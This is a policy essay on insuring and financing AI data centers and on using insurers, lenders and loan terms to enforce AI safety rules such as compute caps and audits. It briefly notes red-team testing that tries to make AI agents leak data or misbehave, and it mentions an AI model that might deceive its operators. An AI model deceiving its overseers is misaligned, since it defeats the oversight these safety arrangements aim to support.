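| Construction (builder's risk) | Damage to the site and materials before completion |
| Delay in start-up | Income lost because damage postponed the opening |
| Project cargo | Equipment lost or damaged on the way to the site |
| Property and business interruption | Damage to the finished site, and income lost during repairs |
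| Cyber and technology errors | Losses from attacks, and customers' claims over failed services |
| Liability | Injury to other people or damage to their property |

Several companies may buy these policies for one site. When a technology company rents the building, the developer usually insures the structure and the tenant insures the servers it installs, according to *Data center construction*, a brochure from the large insurance broker Marsh.

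Lenders decide much of the insurance a borrower buys. Those that can recover their money only from the project review its insurance closely. They often expect the borrower, rather than the building contractor, to buy the construction, liability and delay cover. They also want the borrower to keep agreed policies in force until it repays the loan. Marsh notes that technology companies that pay for construction themselves often skip the delay cover. In CoreWeave's May loan, the borrower must tell its insurers to pay any claims into a designated account, so the money doesn't simply go to the parent company.

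Most of these policies pay for lost income only if something physical has been damaged. Outages seldom meet this condition (Wood, 2026, *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*), so a data center that loses grid power for two weeks may get nothing for the lost rent. For the same reason, a late export license would not normally lead to a claim for delay. The insurer loses nothing if the chips never arrive, so it has no financial reason to check the license.

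Insurers that pay lenders when a borrower defaults stand to lose money if a data center loses its license or its main customer, so they have a reason to ask about its tenants. They could ask the same questions that banks began asking in November 2026. But demand for this cover is already straining these insurers' capacity, according to Marsh's Alex Wolfson in *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test* (Recamara, 2026).

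### Building a large limit from many insurers

Data centers have grown faster than the insurance market. The average insured value of a project rose from about $150 million to $3 billion in five years, according to figures from the insurer Zurich in Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Insurance Capacity Strained as Average Project Values Surge* (2026). In April 2026, S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* put the construction value of the largest sites at $10 billion to $30 billion. By June, S&P was using a range of $20 billion to $50 billion, according to Wells's *Hyperscale data centres a growing but increasingly selective opportunity for re/insurers* (2026).

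Insurers have responded by covering the largest loss they think likely instead of the full value. Engineers estimate this figure, called the probable maximum loss, by working out the damage from a severe fire or tornado if some of the safety measures fail. In ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured*, Sedat Kunt of Marsh said he would start with a limit of $2.5 billion for a $10 billion project and then refine it.

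Suppose a developer buys that limit in two layers. Ten insurers share the first $500 million equally, and ten others share the next $2 billion equally. If a fire does $900 million of damage, each insurer in the first layer pays $50 million and each in the second pays $40 million. If a tornado does $4 billion of damage, the insurers pay the full $2.5 billion and the developer bears the other $1.5 billion. This example leaves out the deductible.

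Brokers prepare programs in which groups of insurers agree in advance to share such risks.

| Source of cover in 2026 | Limit for one project or site |
|---|---|
| Munich Re, for construction | About $250 million, after its own reinsurance |
| Marsh's Nimbus program | $2.7 billion |
| Willis's construction program | About $3 billion |
| Aon's lifecycle program | $3.5 billion in April, $5 billion in July |
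| The whole market, as Willis estimated in July | Up to $15 billion |

The limits should not be added together, because an insurer may take part in several programs. Snape (2026) calculates in *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* that covering $10 billion would take 40 insurers the size of Munich Re, each providing $250 million.

Developers buy limits below the market's maximum. Marsh's clients with very large data centers usually have between $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion of cover, and Kunt knew of only three policies in the industry above $5 billion. Delay cover uses much of the available capacity, because the rent lost during a long delay can be almost as large as the cost of construction. Without delay cover, Kunt said, Marsh could arrange $8 billion or $9 billion.

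S&P's Patricia Kwan estimated that insurance covers a third to a half of a large campus's value. In November, *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) still put the uninsured share at up to half. Willis disagrees that the gap is mainly a shortage, and said in InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026) that many firms buy more cover than they need because nobody has modeled their risks properly. Willis has a point, since one fire is unlikely to destroy every building on a campus, but a tornado could hit several at once. The estimates also rest on little experience, because no data center of this size has yet had a major loss.

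Lenders care about the gap because they want cover for the full value of their collateral. According to Wells, S&P thinks the gap could limit borrowing if lenders treat only the insured part of a site as recoverable after a disaster. An insurer's refusal could then make a project smaller or more expensive. It would affect a large cloud company less, because the company can absorb the risk itself or use a captive, an insurance company it owns. Oil companies such as ExxonMobil have long insured deepwater projects this way.

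### What the insurers inspect

Insurers ask detailed questions about data centers, almost all about damage. Before construction, they check whether the contractors have experience with such work, whether the cooling system uses unproven parts, and what the plans are for heavy lifts and power connections. They worry particularly about water, because a leak can ruin expensive equipment. FM Global, a large property insurer, is known for its strict building design requirements.

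A data center's location affects its insurance risk as much as its design does. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimates that over 40% of US data center capacity is in areas with significant tornado risk, and more than a quarter is in areas with frequent large hail. Developers also build campuses within about 20 miles of one another, according to Insurance Business' *AI data centers face mounting insurance risks, Swiss Re warns*, so a single storm could cause claims at several of them. An insurer therefore wants to know which nearby sites it already covers.

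None of this information shows who uses the chips or what for. A server's fire risk is the same whether it trains a banned customer's model or ranks videos. An insurer that covers lost rent may learn the main tenant's name because it has to estimate the rent, but it has no reason to ask about the tenant's customers.

Cargo insurance could be more useful for enforcing export controls. A cargo insurer may know the value, route and destination of a shipment of servers, and Aon (2026) offers up to $500 million of this cover in its data center program. Morgan Lewis' *The AI Data Center Boom* (2025) explains that construction policies can also cover equipment stored off site, depending on their wording. Investigators could compare insurers' records with import records and leases, as they might have done with Megaspeed. Smugglers can lie about the destination or ship without insurance, and chips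 are small and valuable enough to move in lots that the owner can afford to lose.

### No equivalent of a ship's certificate

Ports can turn away a tanker that has no valid insurance certificate, but no country or US state appears to require similar proof of insurance from a data center before it can operate or connect to the internet. Most US states require employers to insure their workers against injury, and a lender or landlord may ask for a certificate of insurance, but neither requirement concerns harm done with the data center's computing power.

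Ohio has a requirement similar in form. In July 2025 its utility regulator approved terms that require new data centers served by the power company AEP Ohio to show that they are financially viable and to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. The rule protects other electricity customers from the cost of unused power lines. It shows that a state can demand financial proof before a data center gets an essential service, although the checkpoint here is the power company rather than an insurer.

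Insurance would be a weaker checkpoint for data centers than for ships, even if a state required it. A government can influence most ship insurers through the pool they share, but brokers assemble each data center's coverage separately, and a rich owner can insure itself. A data center also stays in one country, so that country's government can act against it directly.

### Cover for harm caused by AI systems

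Property insurance does not pay when an AI system gives someone dangerous advice or wrongly rejects a loan application. Until recently, a company's ordinary liability policy might have covered such a claim because the policy did not mention AI. Insurers began to address AI explicitly in their policies in 2025.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, produced three generative AI exclusions that insurers could attach to general liability policies from January 2026. One removes cover for both physical harm and injuries such as defamation, another removes cover only for injuries such as defamation, and the third applies to a company's finished products and work. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional mistakes. It applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI.

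In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time. An Aon executive told the newspaper that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not an error by an AI agent that caused 10,000 losses at once. Insurers can spread risk only when their customers' losses are mostly independent, but thousands of companies may rely on the same model.

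An exclusion does not stop a company from using AI, since it can keep running its chatbot without cover and accept the risk of being sued. Sanctions clauses in shipping insurance have the same weakness, but a shipowner who loses cover at least risks trouble in port.

Specialist insurers sell some of the cover that others exclude. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays if an AI product performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched the same year with its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and advertised cover of up to $50 million.

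To meet AIUC-1, a company has to pass an outside audit of how its agent handles security, private data, harmful outputs and errors. Testers try to make the agent leak information or do things it shouldn't, and repeat the tests at least every quarter. Unlike an ordinary certifier, the insurer has its own money at risk if the standard is too weak, but it also earns more if more companies pass. The audit examines a product built on a model, so it can find a customer-service agent that gives refunds it shouldn't. It is much less suited to detecting whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

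The cover available for liability and AI risks is small compared with the possible claims. Aon's data center program offers up to $5 billion of property and construction cover, but only $100 million of liability cover in the United States and $400 million for cyber and technology errors. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another source told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims.

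### Compulsory cover and a government backstop

The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of harm, it can pay at most a tenth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the rest. Compulsory cover would make an insurer responsible for part of the excess, which would give the insurer a reason to supervise the developer.

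In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The plan was mainly meant to compensate individual victims, and it capped payments at €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission left the insurance requirement out of the liability law it proposed in 2022, and withdrew that proposal in 2025.

Proposals for covering AI catastrophes are usually modeled on nuclear insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor site must carry private insurance, currently about $500 million. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that AI developers should be required to carry insurance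 on this model. It predicts that insurers would pool their capacity and, with no competitors to undercut them, would fund safety research, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is more cautious about whether insurers would do this unprompted. It proposes requiring developers to carry large amounts of cover for specific catastrophic risks, and barring them from meeting that requirement with a pure captive. Without that ban, a rich developer could set up its own insurer, pay it a premium and avoid outside scrutiny.

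If no insurer offers $10 billion of cover for AI catastrophes, a law requiring that much would ban the activity until one does. Some supporters of a slowdown might welcome a ban, but insurers would be deciding whether the activity goes ahead, and they may have refused cover only because they lacked data.

A government could instead promise to pay the largest losses. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged very high prices for it. In 2002, Congress created a program that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and has the Treasury pay most of a very large loss. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover some of this later through a levy on policyholders. The same arrangement for AI would make cover easier to buy, but it would weaken insurers' reason to supervise the companies they insure, since taxpayers would bear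 the worst losses. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout suggests charging developers a fee based on risk, set with the help of expert surveys. The fee would preserve some incentive for safety, but only if the experts could tell safer developers from more dangerous ones.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurance can make people less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, 2012) argues that insurers often more than make up for this by charging careless customers more, refusing to cover dangerous practices, inspecting premises, giving advice and learning from thousands of claims. It also argues that insurers sometimes regulate better than a government agency, because they lose money when they get it wrong.

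Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers mostly do much less than this. Monitoring is expensive, and a customer who dislikes it can move to another insurer. If one insurer pays for research into preventing losses, its competitors can copy the findings. An insurer can often protect its profits more cheaply by raising prices or excluding the risk, as the new AI exclusions illustrate.

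The best evidence for Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument comes from cases in which insurers could observe the risk and charge for it. American owners of underground fuel tanks must show that they can pay for leaks, and many states set up public funds that met this requirement and charged every owner about the same. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the 1990s, so owners had to buy private insurance priced partly on the age and type of tank. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that the change cut leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 in eight years. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that American drivers who let a car insurer track them became 30% safer while it monitored them.

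Other evidence supports the skeptics. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states between 1970 and 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory, and found that wider coverage led to more traffic deaths. Most insurers then could not see how a customer drove from day to day. The difference between the two car studies suggests that insurance's effect on safety depends on whether the insurer observes the customer's conduct, not on whether the law requires a policy.

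Cyber insurance is the closest comparison to AI insurance, because the technology changes quickly and one flaw can affect many customers. After heavy losses around 2020 to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, insurers raised prices and began to require measures such as a second login step. In 2023, Marsh McLennan's researchers compared customers' answers on insurance forms with their later claims. They found that companies that had removed unnecessary software and access from their systems were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. Insurers therefore have useful evidence about which defenses work, but the study doesn't prove that insurers reduced incidents, since careful companies may have taken these measures anyway.

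Insurance seems to have increased the size of ransom payments. Tom Meurs and colleagues studied several hundred attacks in the Netherlands and found that insured victims were no more likely to pay than uninsured ones, but paid about 2.8 times as much when they did. Criminals may demand more from insured victims, or insured companies may be richer in ways the study could not fully measure. In 2023, researchers at RUSI also found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay.

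Insurers also learn less from attacks than they could. Schwarcz, Daniel Woods and Josephine Wolff interviewed people who respond to cyberattacks and found that lawyers often direct the investigation and discourage written reports that a victim's opponents could use in court. Insurers chose to exclude the largest attacks from coverage. From March 2023, Lloyd's required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function.

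These cases are a poor guide to an AI disaster that has never happened, because the successful insurers had many claims to learn from. If ten developers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of five years without one would be about 95%. If the risk were ten times higher, the chance would still be about 61%. An insurer would therefore learn little from five such years about which risk estimate is right, even though the fair annual premium for $10 billion of cover would be $10 million per developer at the lower risk and $100 million at the higher.

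Nuclear insurers also had few accidents to learn from and relied partly on engineering models that trace how a failed pump or valve could lead to a release of radiation. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* expects AI insurers to build similar causal models. That would be harder because engineers understand how reactors fail far better than anyone understands how an AI model might deceive its operators or help an attacker. A government regulator could also close nuclear plants, so we cannot credit insurance alone for their safety record.

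The policy limit also affects what an insurer would work to prevent. An insurer that covers losses up to $1 billion gains by making a disaster less likely, but not by reducing a $100 billion disaster to a $10 billion one, since it pays $1 billion either way. To help with the largest harms, compulsory insurance would have to give insurers access to test results and security records before an accident. Another authority would still have to limit the damage above the insured amount.

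## Using finance to enforce AI safety rules

An insurer that covered AI disasters would want to see a developer's test results, and a lender or lessor could ask for them too. These firms might therefore enforce rules on how companies build AI models and limits on who gets the chips. Writing such rules into a contract is fairly easy, but it is harder to find someone who can check compliance, and a lender's interests sometimes conflict with the rules.

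### Four safety rules as contract terms

| Rule | What the contract would say | Evidence | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | A customer renting chips must report any run above a set size before starting it. The provider's loan requires this term in every large rental. | Records of how many chips ran, how hard and for how long | The compute provider, then an engineer working for the lenders |
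| Protect model weights | A developer's loan or cyber policy requires it to meet a named security standard and report any theft within days. | Results of test break-ins, access logs, a list of people who can copy the weights | Security testers approved by the lender or insurer |
| Allow outside testing | A loan or liability policy requires an audit every year and before each major release. | The auditor's report, including what the auditor was able to see | Independent auditors |
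| Stay under an international compute cap | The lender pays for chips only after seeing an inspector's certificate. | An inventory of all the developer's chips, and usage records from every site | Inspectors working under the agreement |

Reports of training runs help only if someone can combine them. Suppose a developer splits a run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's training threshold, equally among five providers. Each provider handles 2 × 10²⁴ operations, so none has to report. Lowering the reporting threshold to 10²⁴ would require all five to report. But the 2,048 chips in the earlier rental example would reach that level in under six days, whether they were training a model or answering users' questions. A government office that received every report could match the five that belong together, but a bank that lends to one provider could not.

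Lenders have the most reason to enforce security rules, because a developer whose best model is stolen may lose the income it needs to repay its loan. National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026), an article by the law firm Goulston & Storrs, suggests that lenders to AI companies consider requiring internal controls on AI and reports of serious model failures. Lenders could also ask borrowers to state that they know of no misuse of their models. The firm does not expect such terms to become standard soon. Lenders also care mainly about their own losses. If thieves used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals would bear much of the damage, so lenders have little reason to demand defenses strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service.

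The usefulness of a testing clause depends on how much the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, roughly the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company. Only at the fourth could they rule out serious deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth was feasible in January 2026. The paper also warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, while lenders typically receive reports monthly or quarterly.

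The clause also has to say what happens if a model fails a safety test. A developer that holds back a dangerous model may miss the income its lenders are counting on. Those lenders would then want it to release the model, so they are poor judges of whether it should.

A compute cap applies to everything a developer owns or rents, but a lender sees only the sites it finances. Special hardware might help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that could prove how they were used or block uses that break a rule. It finds that blocking adds little in most training data centers, because a company willing to break the rules openly would switch to ordinary chips. The paper finds it more promising to use hardware that keeps the weights of powerful models on approved machines, if inspectors also confirm that no large training run is happening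 elsewhere. Chip owners could also bind themselves for a limited time, which would suit a loan because the borrower could renew its commitment each time it drew money.

### How the Equator Principles work

The closest precedent for safety conditions in loans is the Equator Principles, a voluntary framework for managing the environmental and social risks of large projects. Ten financial institutions launched it in 2003. It covers project loans where the project costs at least $10 million, as well as some corporate loans. Suppose a company wants to borrow money to build a dam. The bank then takes these steps:

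1. It rates the project A, B or C according to how much harm it could do.
2. It requires the borrower to assess the harm, consult the people affected and give them a way to complain.
3. For category A and some category B projects, it has an independent consultant review the borrower's work.
4. It writes the borrower's promises into the loan agreement.
5. It arranges independent monitoring and reports each year on how it has applied the Principles.

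The bank should refuse a client that will not or cannot comply. An independent reviewer checks each full signatory's procedures at least once every three years. But signatories are not allowed to organize a collective boycott of a client, because competition law requires each bank to decide for itself. Banks that agreed among themselves to refuse an unsafe AI developer could also break competition law, unless a law required them to refuse.

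The Equator Principles had 126 signatories in June 2026, down from 138, according to *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) by BankTrack, a group that campaigns against harmful bank lending. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Wells Fargo and Bank of America left in 2024, after changes to the Principles' governance and signatory rules. All four said the Principles would continue to inform their work, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles* (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024). In 2026 JPMorgan and Citi put an export-control clause in the draft loan to Bridge Data Centres, which American law gave them a reason to do.

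### Did projects change, or only paperwork?

The best evidence that the Principles changed loans comes from the same four banks. Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, in *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices* (ESG means environmental, social and governance), studied 17,643 corporate loans from 2001 to 2007. The banks adopted the Principles at different times between 2003 and 2006, so the researchers could compare each bank's loans before and after adoption with similar loans from banks that had not yet adopted.

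Where the loan agreements were available, loans from the adopting banks became about 19 percentage points more likely to include an environmental condition. The environmental text grew by 164 words, compared with an average of 256. Loans with these conditions were also more likely to end early or be renegotiated, which suggests that banks enforced some of them. Borrowers paid about 0.45 percentage points less interest, perhaps because the banks considered them safer. The fall was 0.20 points, and statistically weaker, in estimates that controlled for fixed differences between borrowers.

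The evidence of less pollution is weaker. Borrowers' emissions scores rose by about 8 points out of 100, but the researchers had scores for only 3,042 of the loans. The score measures a company's commitment to reducing emissions as well as its efficiency in doing so, so a company might raise its score by writing a better policy document. The test did not control for fixed differences between borrowers, so cleaner companies may simply have chosen these banks. The loans studied were ordinary corporate loans, while the Principles mainly govern loans for single projects.

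The campaign group BankTrack examined 37 projects in high-risk sectors such as oil, mining and hydropower, looking for evidence of a process for consulting affected people and a way for them to complain. Evidence of at least one was missing for 24 projects, and evidence of both was missing for 16. *Trust Us, We're Equator Banks, Part II*, BankTrack's closer study of nine projects, found that seven had published no detailed information on how to file a complaint. BankTrack also found that none of eight projects fully met the Principles' climate requirements. BankTrack chose high-risk projects and opposes many of them, and a missing document does not prove that nobody consulted the residents. But without public evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether a bank enforced its conditions.

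Ray (2018) studied infrastructure projects in the Andean Amazon that development banks had financed under their own safeguards. Requirements to consult affected communities in advance significantly limited deforestation, but formal complaint procedures had no significant effect. *The Equator Principles*, a paper for a United Nations inquiry into sustainable finance, concluded that banks adopted the Principles mainly to protect their reputations and manage risk, and that the banks themselves changed little.

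The lesson for AI is that lenders can get borrowers to accept conditions, and sometimes enforce them, but this does not necessarily make projects safer. According to the Equator Principles (2026) guidance on data centers, a lender has the most influence while the borrower is still choosing the site and design, and little once the building is operating. That timing works for conditions on water and power, but developers decide what to train and release after the data center opens, when the lender's influence is lowest. The guidance also notes that the borrower may not control its tenants' computers, and it leaves "the intended purpose of the data centre" to each bank's own policies.

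### Who has proposed enlisting financiers

Few writers have proposed making lenders enforce AI safety rules, and the proposals below would not make a bank liable for lending to an unsafe developer. *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) comes close, naming large asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds among those who should act on the most advanced AI because they have trillions of dollars at stake in it. Brundage and colleagues want investors and insurers to help pay for public assessments of the quality of AI audits. These would help financiers tell strict auditors from lenient ones, but would not oblige them to act on the results.

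*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) recommends that insurers reward customers who adopt robust safety and security standards for AI agents, and that reinsurers encourage or require insurers to recognize those standards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that its proposed insurance mandate would work best if it led to a single specialized insurer, ideally one that developers own together, like the mutual clubs that insure shipowners. Developers then could not shop around for a more lenient insurer. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

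AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to hold catastrophe bonds as a condition of a license. Investors in such a bond put up money in advance, earn interest if no disaster happens, and lose some or all of the money if one does. They would therefore have a reason to study a developer's safety before buying, but would have a right to inspect the developer only if the bond's terms granted it.

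Proposals to enforce AI rules through the owners of computing power are older and more detailed than proposals to do so through finance. Ansari writes that Egan and Heim called for the US government to require compute providers to check the identity of customers developing advanced AI. Heim and colleagues extended that argument by proposing four roles for providers.

### Developers that need no lender

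The richest developers hardly depend on lenders, so rules enforced through loans would fall mostly on smaller companies. A $5 million audit, for example, would equal 1% of a $500 million loan to a start-up but less than 0.02% of Meta's $30 billion bond sale. If audits were required only for loans, a start-up might have to pay for one that a much more capable developer could skip.

A developer that never borrows may still depend on lenders, because it rents computing power from companies that do. A neocloud's lenders could require safety terms in its largest customer contracts and exempt customers that rent less than a certain amount of computing power. But the neocloud needs a customer like Meta more than Meta needs any one neocloud. Shareholders can also put pressure on a company, which is the hope in *Who Can Say No?*, but Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta.

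A license requirement would solve this problem, because every developer would need the insurance or audit whether or not it borrowed. The licensing regulator would then do most of the enforcing, and the financier would mainly price the risk.

### Punishment without a hearing

A bank that suspects a customer can close the account without proving anything in court. In 2023 the British private bank Coutts closed the account of the politician Nigel Farage, and internal documents showed that it had considered his political views as well as commercial reasons. Britain has since adopted rules for contracts signed from April 2026 that require banks, with exceptions, to give customers 90 days' notice and an explanation when closing an account.

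The same rule would not work well for AI training. The 2,048 chips in the earlier example would pass the EU threshold in less than two months, so a developer with 90 days' notice could finish a banned run before losing its chips. But an immediate shutdown on mere suspicion could ruin a lawful company.

A contract could separate a short pause from a lasting penalty. The lender would explain its concern, have the provider suspend the disputed run, and send the dispute to an independent expert, who must decide within ten days. Pausing the whole data center in the earlier loan example would cost the borrower about $12 million in rent, so the pause should cover only the suspect customer. The contract must also specify who pays for a mistaken pause, because a lender would seldom order one if it had to cover the full loss and would order too many if it never paid.

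People whom a dangerous model might harm also need a way to complain, and the Equator Principles show how easily a private arrangement can neglect them. In 2019, 79 civil society groups and partners called for a central body to hear complaints. The signatories agreed to consider one, but BankTrack says their chair later ruled it out. Ray's results suggest that complaint procedures would not be enough and that consulting people before a project begins may prevent more harm.

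### Moving to other lenders and countries

If some banks demand safety tests, a developer can borrow from banks that do not. Peer pressure among banks can slow this. *Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (2019) analyzed 18,729 collaborations between banks and found that those under the most peer pressure were 33% more likely to adopt the Equator Principles. Banks that lend together need common terms, so a few large banks can spread a standard.

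But banks can abandon voluntary standards quickly. Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo left a climate alliance of banks in December 2024, and Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan followed within days, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025). A law would make it harder for banks to withdraw, but it would not bind foreign lenders, and Chinese banks have already shown that they can lend on a large scale.

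Chips are harder to replace than loans, so export controls could make it hard for a developer to build new data centers in a country the rule doesn't cover. An international agreement could also require its members to deny chips to developers in countries that had not joined. These measures would make moving to such countries less attractive, but export officials and chip makers would enforce them instead of banks.

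### Regulating developers or chip makers directly

Developers know far more than any lender about what they train, how they protect it and how it performs in tests, so a government could impose the first three rules on them directly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts rules that regulators wrote for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Developers would report dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches in their internal models to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to specialists who could prepare defenses. They would also commit in advance to steps they would take if risks built up across the industry. Mehta proposes this because discovering a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it. A testing clause in a loan has the same weakness.

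Direct regulation needs standards and competent auditors too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a federal framework proposed by OpenAI on these grounds, because the framework lists severe-risk tests, comparable public reports, outside audits and conditions for government purchases without stating the earlier steps they depend on. A bank would have the same difficulty, since it also needs a written standard to enforce.

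Chip makers are better placed to help enforce a compute cap, because they know how many chips they sold and to whom, and could build limits into new ones. But they lose track of chips after resale, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, and they profit from selling more.

Lenders could require a safety certificate before releasing money for chips. A regulator would audit the developer and issue the certificate, and the lender would confirm that it matched the borrower and the site, as it might with an export license. The lender would not have to judge whether a model was safe, and a developer that lost its certificate could appeal to the regulator or a court. The check would miss developers that do not borrow. It would also be only as reliable as the regulator, and a developer might look for a lenient one, as shipowners do when they choose where to register a ship.
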